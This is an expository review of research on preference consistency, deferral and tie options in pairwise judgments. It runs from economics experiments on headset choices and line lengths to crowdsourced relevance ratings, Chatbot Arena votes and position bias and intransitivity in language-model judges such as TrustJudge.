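Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the two groups on several measures, using only the menus from which people picked a headset. A direct reversal means picking A when B was available and, from another menu, B when A was available. The broader count of revealed-preference violations also includes longer cycles. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices one would have to delete to make the rest consistent. The Swaps index also measures how bad each inconsistent choice was, by counting the better headsets the participant passed over.

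| Both experiments combined | Forced | Free to defer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with no inconsistent choices | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Average direct reversals | 3.63 | 2.65 | 0.020 |
| Average violations, longer cycles included | 15.02 | 12.19 | 0.014 |
| Average Houtman–Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Average Swaps index | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.035 |

All five measures favor the free group, but they are not independent evidence because they describe the same choices. The gap in the first row was 14 percentage points in each experiment and was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25 points. The typical participant in both groups made no inconsistent choices, so a few very inconsistent people strongly influence the averages. In the second experiment, the free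 group even had the higher average on the third measure (20.76 against 18.43).

### More consistent, or fewer hard choices?

Someone who defers on a menu cannot make an inconsistent choice there, so the group that was free to defer might look more consistent only because its members made fewer choices.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues respond with economist Reinhard Selten's measure, which takes the share of participants who were fully consistent and subtracts the share of simulated random choosers who would also have been consistent on the same menus. The subtraction makes no difference in the forced group, because a random chooser would be consistent across all 26 menus about once in 2.83 billion attempts. In the free group it removes almost ten points. The resulting scores are 0.570 for forced choice and 0.609 for free choice, so the gap falls from 14 points to about 4. The paper does not report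 a test of whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, and with these sample sizes it easily could be.

The correction is too harsh on participants who deferred on every menu. Such a participant adds one to both numbers, so she contributes nothing to the score, just like a participant who chose inconsistently. The correction is also too lenient, because people presumably defer on the menus they find hardest, and the menus they answer are then easier than average. The simulated choosers face the same menus that each participant answered, but the simulation treats all menus as equally hard. No simulation of random choice can correct for this.

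The same results suggest that the forced group's extra inconsistency came largely from people who would have deferred if they could. Of the 100 free participants who never deferred, about 67 were consistent throughout. If having the option made no difference to people like them, the forced group's overall rate of 57% implies that somewhat under 40% of its would-be deferrers were consistent. In the free group, about 78% of those who did defer were consistent on the menus they answered. Some of that difference is automatic, since random choices on those menus would have been consistent about 28% of the time.

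A personality questionnaire gave similar evidence. At the end of each session, participants rated 22 statements such as "I find it easy to make decisions". Among the most indecisive third, 47% of the forced participants were consistent, compared with 78% of the free ones. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. Because participants answered after making their choices, an hour of forced decisions might have affected how indecisive they felt. Still, we would expect this pattern if forcing only affects people who have trouble choosing.

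Costa-Gomes and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person picks a headset only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. One participant preferred two of the headsets to two others but would not choose between the top two, and deferred when all four were on offer. The model fitted 30% of the deferring participants perfectly, and fitted 81% of them better than standard rational choice did. The standard model was easy to beat because it doesn't allow for deferral.

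The researchers mostly attribute the result to people skipping the hard choices. In their view, some participants had gaps in their preferences. Deferral let them leave those gaps open, while forced choice made them fill the gaps in inconsistent ways. This explanation does not require anyone's judgment to improve. The deferrals would still be useful to someone building a preference dataset, because they would mark the pairs on which a forced verdict is least reliable.

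Practice also accounts for part of the gap. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the free group showed no significant change. Excluding everyone's first five decisions shrank the gap in the share of consistent participants from 14 percentage points to 8. Having to choose may have helped forced participants work out what they wanted. Annotation projects that discard a warm-up batch might therefore see a smaller effect of forcing.

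The results are a weaker guide to pairwise annotation than they first appear, because most of the menus had three or more headsets, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found little evidence of cycles among the ten menus with only two. They therefore ran a third experiment in Alicante, in which people chose between two money lotteries at a time, covering all 15 pairs of six lotteries. This design is the closest to a set of annotated pairs, and cycles were more common in it. Participants who deferred were significantly more consistent than both the forced group and the free participants who never deferred, but the number of cycles did not differ significantly between the forced and free groups as a whole.

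Deferring is also different from answering "equal". A person might defer because two headsets are incomparable, or because they are so alike that she prefers to put off choosing. In the first experiment, the researchers asked after each two-headset menu whether participants had found the options equally good, but left those answers out of the published analysis because participants had no strict incentive to report indifference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design that combines forced and free treatments with the option of selecting several items.

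### Pairs with nothing to choose between

Besides the 26 menus, participants in the first headset experiment saw five "menus" with a single headset on each. There was nothing to compare, and deferring could only cost money, yet 58 people in the free group, about two fifths of those who had passed the comprehension quiz, deferred on at least one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 from the main analysis because their other deferrals were hard to interpret, and report that the results are stronger with them included. Even so, many people evidently deferred for reasons other than difficulty in comparing.

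One control for forced choice is to offer two identical items. In taste tests, researchers call this a placebo pair. Tasters receive two samples of the same product and say which they prefer. Annotation studies could similarly show the same response twice under different labels and make the rater choose. If raters picked the left-hand copy 70% of the time, the 20 points above chance would measure their bias towards that position, because the copies don't differ in quality.

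However, the control can miss biases in how raters break ties. Identical responses have the same length, tone and formatting, so a rater who breaks ties by choosing the longer answer might appear unbiased. To detect a length rule, researchers would need pairs that differ in length but little else, such as a response and a close but longer paraphrase. Even then, they would be testing only how raters handle roughly equal responses. A rater could choose at random between two paraphrases but still always favor warmth when she cannot rank a warm answer against an exact one.

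## What happens when human raters may report a tie

An "equal" button can remove or create intransitive triads, depending on how far apart the responses are and how reliably raters use the button.

### Differences too small to report

Suppose three responses have qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and a rater names a winner only when two responses differ by more than 1. She ties the first with the second and the second with the third, because each gap is 0.6. She prefers the third to the first, because they differ by 1.2. This pattern is an inequality triad, and she will produce it every time without making a mistake. If she had to pick a winner in each pair, and could see which of two close responses was slightly better, her choices would form a consistent ranking.

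Economists usually assumed that indifference is transitive, which requires people to tell apart any two values, however close. Luce (1956) dropped that assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Duffy and Smith (2024) retell his example in *The random thickness of indifference*. The first cup of coffee in a long row has no sugar, and each of the others has one gram more than the cup before. A drinker has no preference between neighboring cups but certainly has one between the first and the last.

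In a semiorder, A beats B exactly when A's quality exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. This rule allows inequality triads but no other intransitive ones. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is more than two thresholds above C, so A also beats C, which rules out a tie or a cycle. Mixed and cyclic triads therefore suggest another cause, such as errors or a changing threshold.

Under the rule, if A beats B and B beats C, no fourth response can tie with all three either. It would have to lie within one threshold of both A and C, which are more than two thresholds apart. Suppose the warm answer about the dog is improved twice. If a rater prefers each new version to the one before but ties the exact answer with all three versions, no fixed threshold on a single quality can explain her verdicts.

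When three responses are exactly equal in quality, the tie option instead helps keep a rater's judgments transitive. If she ties all three pairs, her judgments are transitive, while forced coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If every gap in quality is well above the threshold below which she reports a tie, she ranks the responses the same way in both formats.

### Two statistical models of ties

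Real raters are less steady than this, so statisticians treat each verdict as partly random. The standard model for forced choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item i a strength π_i and lets i beat j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). It has no room for ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 and Davidson in 1970, and researchers now apply both extensions to language models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the probability of a tie in each:

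Rao–Kupper: P(tie) = (κ² − 1)π_iπ_j / [(π_i + κπ_j)(κπ_i + π_j)]

Davidson: P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / [π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j)]

The Rao–Kupper model is in effect a semiorder with noise, and κ sets its threshold. An item's quality is the logarithm of its strength. The rater perceives the difference in quality between two items with some random error and reports a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than log κ. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) writes the model in this threshold form. There are no ties when κ is 1, and in general two items of equal strength tie with probability (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

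Davidson's ν sets how common ties are without assuming a threshold. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) points out that two equal items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing i over j are π_i to π_j, whatever other options are available. Adding a tie option therefore leaves the odds among decisive votes unchanged. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the Rao–Kupper model violates this axiom. Its threshold turns a larger share of the weaker item's wins into ties than of the stronger item's.

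The next table compares the two models when both are set to give 40% ties between equal items. A strength ratio of 4 means the stronger item would win 80% of forced choices.

| Strength ratio | Rao–Kupper: stronger wins / tie / weaker wins | Davidson: stronger wins / tie / weaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 40% / 30% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| 2 | 46% / 36% / 18% | 41% / 39% / 20% |
| 4 | 63% / 27% / 10% | 52% / 35% / 13% |
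| 9 | 79% / 16% / 5% | 64% / 29% / 7% |

As the items move apart in strength, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model, but both models treat a tie as evidence that the two items are close in strength. Firth and colleagues explain that in Davidson's model, an item's data enter the estimate only as its wins plus half its ties. A tie between the warm answer and the exact one pulls their estimated strengths together by the same amount whether the rater thinks they are equally good or cannot compare them.

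Whether a tie option helps also depends on noise. The following table shows the share of intransitive triads in three pools of responses, with a threshold of 1. The "no error" rater perceives quality exactly and flips a coin only when forced to choose between equals. The other rater's errors follow the Rao–Kupper model when ties are allowed and the Bradley–Terry model under forced choice.

| Qualities | No error, forced | No error, ties allowed | With error, forced | With error, ties allowed |
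|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 58% |
| 0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 19% | 50% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 11% |

When raters make errors, the tie option raises the total share of intransitive triads in all three pools, even the one where it worked perfectly without error. As with random answers, cycles become rarer (falling from 19% of triads to 3% in the middle pool), but intransitive triads that include ties increase by more than cycles decrease. For equally good responses, bringing the total below the forced-choice rate takes a 90% tie rate, which requires a threshold of about 3 in the Rao–Kupper model. Under forced choice, a response better by that much would win about 95% of the time.

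### Web pages judged by crowdworkers

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared forced choice with a format that allowed ties, using the same web pages for both. They used 12 search queries from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search engines, and 12 pages for each query, four from each of three relevance grades assigned by TREC's trained judges. This gave 66 pairs and 220 triads per query. Crowdworkers said which of two pages was more relevant, and in the format that allowed ties they could also answer that the two were equivalent.

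At least three workers judged each pair. Hui and Berberich combined their answers by majority vote, used the workers' accuracy on test questions to settle split votes, and measured transitivity on the combined verdicts. Under forced choice, 96% of triads were transitive, compared with 75% when workers could report a tie. Hui and Berberich also broke down the 75% figure by the number of ties in the triad. The last column below shows what random answers would give at the observed tie rate, using the chance formula from earlier.

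| Triads | Number | Transitive | Transitive by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, all | 2,640 | 96% | 75% |
| Ties allowed, all | 2,640 | 75% | 45% |
| – no tie in the triad | 566 | 98% | 75% |
| – one tie | 1,296 | 90% | 50% |
| – two or three ties | 778 | 32% | 18% |

Ties made up 39% of the workers' individual answers, and the triad counts imply the same share among the combined verdicts. At that rate, random answers would make 55% of triads intransitive, so the observed 25% is a little under half the chance level. Under forced choice, 4% of triads were intransitive, about a seventh of the chance level for that format. Forced choice still looks better after allowing for the different chance levels.

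Forced choice produced 97 cycles. With the tie button, there were 11 cycles, 127 mixed triads and 530 inequality triads. The inequality triads, nearly four fifths of the intransitive total, are the only kind that a steady rater with a threshold would produce. The 32% in the last row need not mean that raters were inconsistent, because a rater with a threshold can tie A with B and B with C without tying A with C. Most of the variation between queries follows the same pattern. The query with the fewest triads in the last row (26 of 220) had the highest overall transitivity, 93%, while the one with the most (119) had 61%.

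A steady threshold cannot explain the mixed triads, though, and Hui and Berberich conclude that each worker had a different threshold for naming a winner. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.498 under forced choice to 0.253 with the tie option. To find out why, Hui and Berberich merged the three answers into two in different ways. Counting ties as wins for one side or the other left kappa at about 0.25. Merging the two winning answers, so that the only question was whether a worker had reported a tie, lowered kappa to 0.073, which means the workers hardly agreed on which pairs were ties.

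Few workers would have judged all three pairs in a triad, and whether a pair ended up as a tie depended a good deal on who saw it. The combined verdicts could therefore be intransitive even if every worker was consistent. In an earlier forced-choice study that Hui and Berberich cite, six trained judges each compared all the pairs in their triads, and 99% of the triads were transitive. The two crowdsourced versions also differed in how many judgments each worker made. The average was 55 in the forced-choice version and 20 in the version that allowed ties, which implies about 50 workers in the first and 146 in the second. Some of the extra inconsistency may come from pooling a larger and less practiced crowd.

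The choice of pages also favored forced choice. If workers had ordered the three grades correctly and guessed at random within each grade, only triads drawn from a single grade could have formed a cycle. Each query has 12 such triads out of 220, so random guessing would produce about three cycles and leave 98.6% of triads transitive. The observed 96% is therefore no evidence that workers could distinguish pages of the same grade. With the tie button, workers could have reached 100% by declaring a tie for every pair with equal grades and no others. But they picked a winner in 40% of the equal-grade pairs, and about 180 of their 310 ties were between pages with different grades.

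Hui and Berberich conclude that the tie option lowered the quality and transitivity of the judgments. The conclusion about quality depends on how one treats the pairs to which TREC gave equal grades, because a forced choice can never agree with a tie. If these pairs count as disagreements, forced choices agree with TREC less well than judgments made with the tie option (a kappa of 0.358 against 0.419). Hui and Berberich instead assume that workers forced to choose would agree with the experts' unrecorded preferences on half of these pairs, which raises the kappa for forced choices to 0.530.

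Pairs with different grades avoid this problem. Workers who had to choose picked the higher-graded page in 81% of these pairs. Workers who could report a tie picked it in 62%, picked the lower-graded page in 7% and tied the rest, so they were right 90% of the time when they named a winner. If forcing a choice changed only the tied pairs, workers must have got roughly 62% of those pairs right when they had to choose. Forced answers on pairs that workers would otherwise tie apparently carry some information, but not much.

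### Lines of known length

Relevance grades are opinions, and the crowd exposed about 20 pages that TREC's judges seem to have graded wrongly. Duffy and Smith instead used a task with a correct answer. They showed 113 people pairs of lines, one line at a time, and paid them more for choosing the longer one. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Each person judged each of 12 pairs five times under forced choice and five times with a third answer, which told the computer to flip a coin. The participants knew that the lines were never equal.

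| Difference in pixels | Forced: longer line chosen | Ties allowed: longer / tie / shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% / 19% / 36% |
| 4 | 66% | 54% / 18% / 28% |
| 7 | 74% | 67% / 15% / 18% |
| 11 | 85% | 78% / 11% / 11% |
| 15 | 91% | 85% / 9% / 6% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% / 2% / 1% |

When the difference was one pixel, forced choices were no more accurate than chance, yet participants reported a tie less than a fifth of the time. The tie rate fell gradually as the difference grew, without a sharp cutoff.

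The repetitions show that differences between people's thresholds do not fully explain this. A person with a fixed threshold and perfect perception would tie a given pair either every time or never. In 518 cases, someone tied a particular pair at least once in five attempts, but in only three of those cases did the person tie it all five times. Duffy and Smith call indifference "thick", because it covers real differences, and "random". Twenty-one of the 113 participants never reported indifference.

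Every pair contained the same 240-pixel line, so the experiment has no triads, but its tie rate can serve as an estimate for the earlier argument about equal responses. If raters reported ties on 19% of indistinguishable pairs and otherwise picked at random, about 40% of triads would be intransitive, compared with 25% under forced choice. A tie option would remove intransitivity among equal items only if raters used it far more consistently than these participants did.

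Annotators might report ties, because nobody tells them that one response is always better. The line-comparison experiment may have recorded too few ties, because its instructions discouraged them and participants could also have randomized on their own by picking different lines on different attempts. People who dislike uncertainty might instead report too many ties, because they prefer a coin with known odds to their own unreliable judgment by eye.

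More risk-averse participants chose the third answer more often, as did those who believed that the computer's coin tended to favor other people. There is also some evidence that people who did worse at the forced-choice task used it more. A tie therefore carries information about the rater as well as the pair. Ties took about 6% longer than wrong answers, after allowing for differences between participants and line lengths, so the third answer was not a quick way to skip a hard question.

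Forcing participants to choose gave almost no information about the pairs they would have called ties. Over all 12 pairs, they chose the longer line 76% of the time when forced. When they could report a tie, they chose the longer line 69% of the time and reported a tie 12% of the time. If their other choices would have been the same in both formats, they were right on about 55% of the pairs they would have called ties. Sampling error could easily explain the difference from 50% if they were guessing. The comparable estimate for the web pages was 62%.

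### Counting a tie as half a win

Some analysts count a tie as half a vote for each side instead of modeling ties separately. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated how this affects estimates of quality. Their unit is the difference in quality at which 75% of observers pick the better image. The simulated observers answered "no preference" when a difference fell below a threshold, which varied randomly with a mean of 0.7 units and a standard deviation of 0.3.

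Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the tie option narrowed the confidence intervals, but the estimated differences were always too small because splitting tied votes evenly discards the observers' leanings. Suppose 75 of 100 observers would pick image A if forced to choose. If 40 of the 100 answer "no preference" instead, with 25 of them leaning towards A and 15 towards B, an even split gives A 50 votes plus 20, or 70 in all. The estimated difference then shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.78.

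In the simulation, this error was large enough to cancel the benefit of the narrower intervals. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore recommend forced choice for anyone using their software, which cannot model ties. They add that Davidson's model could remove the bias, but the experimenter would need to show observers identical items to measure how often they answer "no preference" when there is no difference. The simulated observers always had a slight preference to detect, but if people were really guessing, as with the lines one pixel apart, splitting their ties evenly would lose no information.

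Whether ties are dropped or counted as half-votes also affects how many votes a comparison of two models needs. In the arena votes that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* analyzes, one in ten pairs of models has a margin of 13.3 percentage points or less over an even split when ties are dropped. When ties count as half-votes, that cutoff falls to 10.5 points. Reliably detecting a 10.5-point margin takes 300 judgments, compared with 186 for a 13.3-point margin.

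### Tie rates in arena votes

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.8 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between April 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models, 43% between different sizes of one model generation, and 44% between versions of the same model. The median tie rate in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* was much lower, at 11.4%. The difference may be partly because Bakshi and colleagues appear to count "both are bad" votes as ties, and partly because the lower figure comes from heavily sampled pairs, most of which were lopsided. Among the closely matched pairs in that group, the median tie rate was 21.1%.

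Related models tie more often, but when voters name a winner, they favor the better model more strongly than its overall score implies. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a version of Davidson's model with separate parameters for how often a pair ties and how one-sided its decisive votes are, and both were higher for related models.

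Both effects could be explained by a threshold, with voters reporting a tie when the difference they perceive between two answers falls below it. Related models write similar answers, so the perceived difference varies less across prompts. More of these differences fall below the threshold, and those that exceed it more often favor the better model. Bakshi and colleagues mention such a threshold model but leave it for later work.

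Neither standard model fits all the arena evidence. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the winner of a typical pair gets about 82% of the decisive votes. Given the 21.1% tie rate for close pairs, the Rao–Kupper model would predict ties in roughly 15% of votes on such a pair, and Davidson's model 17%. The median tie rate was 11.4%, so ties declined faster than either model predicts. In the largest dataset of Tang and colleagues, however, draws were only 4–11% less likely than average even in the tenth of votes where the competing models' ratings were furthest apart. This fits Davidson's model, in which ties decline slowly, better than Rao–Kupper's threshold model.

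These rates cannot be turned into a count of intransitive triads like Hui and Berberich's, because an arena visitor sees only two answers to a prompt. Researchers can build triads of *models* by pooling votes over many prompts, but a tie between two answers is poor evidence that the models behind them are equally strong. Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving ratings unchanged after every tie in four rating systems. If ties showed that two models were close, this should have made the ratings worse at predicting later votes, but accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though the votes to be predicted still included ties.

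## Ties and intransitivity in language-model judges

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, called a judge. A tie in a judge's data can arise in three ways, two of which don't require the judge to answer "tie".

- Stated ties: the prompt offers "tie" as an answer, and the judge gives it.
- Equal-score ties: the judge scores each response separately, and two scores match.
- Swap-order ties: the judge compares a pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and names a different winner each time. The researchers record the conflict as a tie.

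A judge might call the warm answer and the exact answer about the dog a tie, give each 8 out of 10, or pick whichever it reads first. All three would appear as the same tie in the data.

Equal-score ties can never make a triad intransitive, because comparisons based on a single score for each response are always transitive. A judge that gave every response an 8 would be transitive but useless for choosing between them. Stated ties can produce the same intransitive triads that occur when human raters are allowed to declare a tie. Swap-order ties can too, but for a different reason.

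### How position bias creates ties

Suppose a judge in effect adds a bonus of 1 to the quality of whichever response comes first. If two responses have qualities of 0 and 0.6, whichever comes first wins, so the researchers record a tie. If the qualities are 0 and 1.2, the better response wins in both orders. The bonus works like a threshold of 1, although the judge never treats a difference as too small to report. Like the threshold in a semiorder, the bonus can create inequality triads but not mixed or cyclic ones.

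A judge that picks at random also produces swap-order ties, because its two verdicts on a pair conflict half the time. Asking in both orders therefore removes most cycles even when the verdicts are pure noise. At a 50% tie rate, only about 3% of triads would be cyclic, although 59% would still be intransitive.

Researchers can tell bias from noise by checking which position wins when the verdicts conflict. Random picks would favor each position about equally, while a position bias would mostly favor one.

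Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found many swap-order ties between passages that were clearly unequal by human standards. Four small open-weight judges compared pairs of passages from two years of TREC search evaluations. One passage in each pair came from a higher relevance class, and the prompt forced a choice. Depending on the judge and the year, 24% to 45% of pairs ended in a tie, though the 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because the percentages in its table row add up to only 94%. Even when one of the best passages was paired with an irrelevant one, the verdicts conflicted between the two orders in nearly a third of cases.

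Yu and colleagues interpret these conflicts as the model treating the two passages as equally relevant. Their confidence data make that doubtful. A judge that detected no difference should give its choice a probability close to 50%, but in about 75% of the tied pairs, the judge gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders. Changing the order was enough to move it from near certainty about one passage to near certainty about the other. These high probabilities do not show good judgment, because the judges were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

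A conflict is still useful as a warning. When the two verdicts agreed, the judges picked the higher-graded passage 85–93% of the time.

### Six judges and no cycles

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted each type of intransitive triad for six judges and two collections of 200 texts. The judges chose the text that students would find easier in CLEAR, a collection of school reading passages, and the better essay in ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays. The prompts did not offer a tie, so all the ties are swap-order ties. Each cell below gives the CLEAR figure, then the ASAP 2.0 figure.

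| Judge | Pairs tied | Conflicts favoring first position | Mixed triads | Inequality triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% / 21% | 61% / 21% | 0.8% / 4.9% | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% / 27% | 97% / 3% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 9.5% / 13.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% / 22% | 89% / 2% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 6.2% / 7.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% / 17% | 89% / 2% | 0.8% / 0.0% | 4.1% / 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.2% / 29.3% |
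| Gemma-3-12B | 24% / 16% | 99% / 86% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 7.8% / 4.9% |

No judge produced a cyclic triad on either collection. The published percentages are consistent with totals of only about 240 triads per judge for CLEAR and 225 for ASAP 2.0, so any one judge could still have a true cyclic-triad rate of around 1%.

Most of the ties seem to come from position bias. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts conflicted, it had nearly always chosen the first text on CLEAR and the second essay on ASAP 2.0. The bias switched direction in the same way for both Ministral models, so its direction can depend on the task. GPT-5.4-nano's conflicts were the least one-sided, and it had the highest rate of mixed triads, which can come from noise but not from a fixed bias.

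Position bias matters more when the texts are close in quality. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same winner in both orders for 66% of the CLEAR pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and for 96% in the quarter with the largest gaps. A swap-order tie is therefore some evidence that two texts are close, though not that they are equal.

Brocai and Becker argue that many inequality triads are therefore legitimate, as they are for a human rater with a threshold. They add that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model already gives each item in such a pair a nearly even chance of being preferred. In their view, the usual consistency measures give these errors too much weight.

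Their explanation fits Gemma-3-4B well but the other judges less well. If the texts were evenly spread in quality and a single threshold caused every tie, a judge that tied 78% of pairs would have about 25% inequality triads, close to Gemma's 27.2% on CLEAR. GPT-5.4-mini tied 20% of CLEAR pairs, which should give about 3% inequality triads, or slightly more if the qualities followed a bell curve. It had 9.5%, about what randomly placed ties would produce. Some of those triads must include ties between texts that were not especially close in quality. A position bias that is stronger for some pairs than for others could explain them.

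Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the share of intransitive triads correlated at 0.928 with how often judgments in the two orders conflicted. A strong correlation is unsurprising, since every intransitive triad in the table contains a swap-order tie. Gemma-3-4B also accounts for much of the correlation, which falls to about 0.66 without that judge's two results.

Intransitivity was a poor predictor of how well a judge ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B had over twice as many intransitive triads on CLEAR as GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking correlated almost as strongly with the human ranking (0.676 versus 0.691). The best predictor was how often a judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders when the two texts were far apart in quality.

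Brocai and Becker note that both collections come from education, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers or leaderboards. They chose small judges because larger ones showed ceiling effects. For ASAP 2.0, they had to use whole-number grades to estimate how far apart two essays were, and these grades cannot distinguish a real tie from a small difference. They add that the human rankings are partly subjective.

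Language models' forced choices sometimes contain cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seven models repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, mostly chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the prompt and order fixed, the researchers found more inconsistency than sampling noise around a single score per item could explain.

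Their test was strict, however. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it required A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. A judge would fail if A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 70% of the time and A beat C 75% of the time, although A would still rank above B and B above C. The results therefore do not contradict Brocai and Becker's count of zero, which includes only outright cycles and comes from data in which many conflicting verdicts had already become ties.

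### TrustJudge

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced TrustJudge, a method that tries to reduce intransitivity by breaking ties. They collected responses to 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, two public sets of test questions for chatbots. The responses came from 11 models, ranging from the early Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o. They then gathered 43,200 comparisons for sets of four responses and 50,400 for sets of five. The main judges were three Llama models and GPT-4o.

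In the baseline procedure, the researchers show the judge each pair in both orders, and the judge can answer A, B or tie. If the two answers differ, the researchers record a tie. The baseline therefore counts these swap-order ties together with the ties the judge stated.

TrustJudge offers two ways to break ties. The first, likelihood-aware aggregation, uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the three possible verdicts. Suppose that with the warm answer first, the judge assigns 0.60 to warm, 0.30 to exact and 0.10 to a tie. With the exact answer first, it assigns 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The baseline would record a tie because the most likely winner changed. Aggregation adds the probabilities from both orders, giving 0.95 for warm, 0.85 for exact and 0.20 for a tie, so warm wins. Adding both orders largely cancels out any bias toward whichever answer comes first.

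The second method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It calculates the perplexity of the pair in each order and keeps the verdict from the order with the lower value. If the judge always favors the first answer, the warm answer wins when the warm-first order has lower perplexity, and the exact answer wins otherwise. Lower perplexity has no obvious connection to which answer is better. The paper is also unclear about which text to measure. Its algorithm uses the two responses placed one after the other, but its theoretical argument uses the judge's written reasons.

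The table below shows the aggregation results. The first two columns give the non-transitivity ratio described earlier, which is the share of sets that contain an intransitive triad.

| Judge | Sets of five | Sets of four | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69% → 17.76% | 32.42% → 8.07% | 72.06% → 78.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% → 8.46% | 20.26% → 3.79% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22% → 4.40% | 7.23% → 1.94% | 80.42% → 81.61% |
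| GPT-4o | 24.33% → 6.01% | 11.70% → 2.83% | 78.67% → 81.51% |

The perplexity method did nearly as well for Llama-3.1-70B, reducing the ratio for sets of four to 2.18%, but less well for GPT-4o (4.48%).

These reductions do not prove that TrustJudge orders tied responses correctly. Suppose A ties B, B ties C, and A beats C. If a coin flip settled each tie, the triad would become a cycle only if B beat A and C beat B, which happens a quarter of the time. Coin flips would therefore remove three quarters of inequality triads, and half of mixed ones, without using any information about quality. They would also turn a quarter of all-tied triads into cycles, so the net improvement would be smaller. In the table, the ratios fell by 68–81%. Wang and colleagues compared their two methods with the baseline but not with coin flips, which would have shown how much the probabilities add.

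The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because Wang and colleagues used pairs with a known better response and counted every tie as wrong. Coin flips would turn half of those errors into correct answers on average. They alone would produce Llama-3.1-70B's gain of 1.19 points if 2.4% of its baseline verdicts were ties, and Llama-3.2-3B's gain of 6.85 points if 13.7% were. Without the baseline tie rates, readers cannot tell how much of either gain reflects better judgment.

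Wang and colleagues report that most of the baseline's intransitivity came from ties. They chart the split between "circular" and "inequality" violations but give no percentages for it in the text. Brocai and Becker, citing the 2026 conference version, attribute 85–90% of the intransitivity to ties. The chart's two categories would understate that share because "circular" includes mixed triads, which also contain a tie.

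TrustJudge can also be set to treat small differences as ties. With a tolerance of 0.15, the warm and exact answers in the example would tie, because their totals differ by only 0.10. Wang and colleagues found that their methods reduced intransitivity across the range of tolerances they tried. They recommend a small tolerance and warn that a large one increases uncertainty. A large tolerance also reintroduces a threshold, which brings back inequality triads.

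In a further test, judges compared responses separately for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. With the baseline procedure and Llama-3.1-70B, 44.65% of sets of four contained a violation, compared with 7.23% in the main experiment. The two tests used different questions and responses, so the criteria may not be responsible for the difference. Even so, the result does not support the idea that conflicts between criteria cause most of a judge's intransitivity, since a judge comparing one quality at a time does not have to weigh it against others. Many pairs may be equally coherent or equally factual, leaving the judge to choose by position.

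### Separate scores or a direct comparison?

The scoring method greatly affects how often a judge ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 evaluated the same 7,000 pairs in two ways. When it scored each response from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the responses directly and could answer "tie", only 3.9% of the pairs tied.

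The extra verdicts were mostly informative. The paper's accuracy measure counts a tie as half right, so breaking ties at random would not raise accuracy on average. Accuracy rose from 60.5% with separate scores to 80.6% with direct comparison. For pairs where separate scores produced a tie but the reference judgment did not, GPT-5's direct verdicts were right 66.3% of the time when the reference gap was small and 94.1% when it was large.

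GPT-5 may have been too reluctant to declare ties in the direct comparison. Its separate scores were tied in about 520 pairs where the reference scores were also tied. It answered "tie" only about 270 times in all, so it must have named a winner in many of those pairs.

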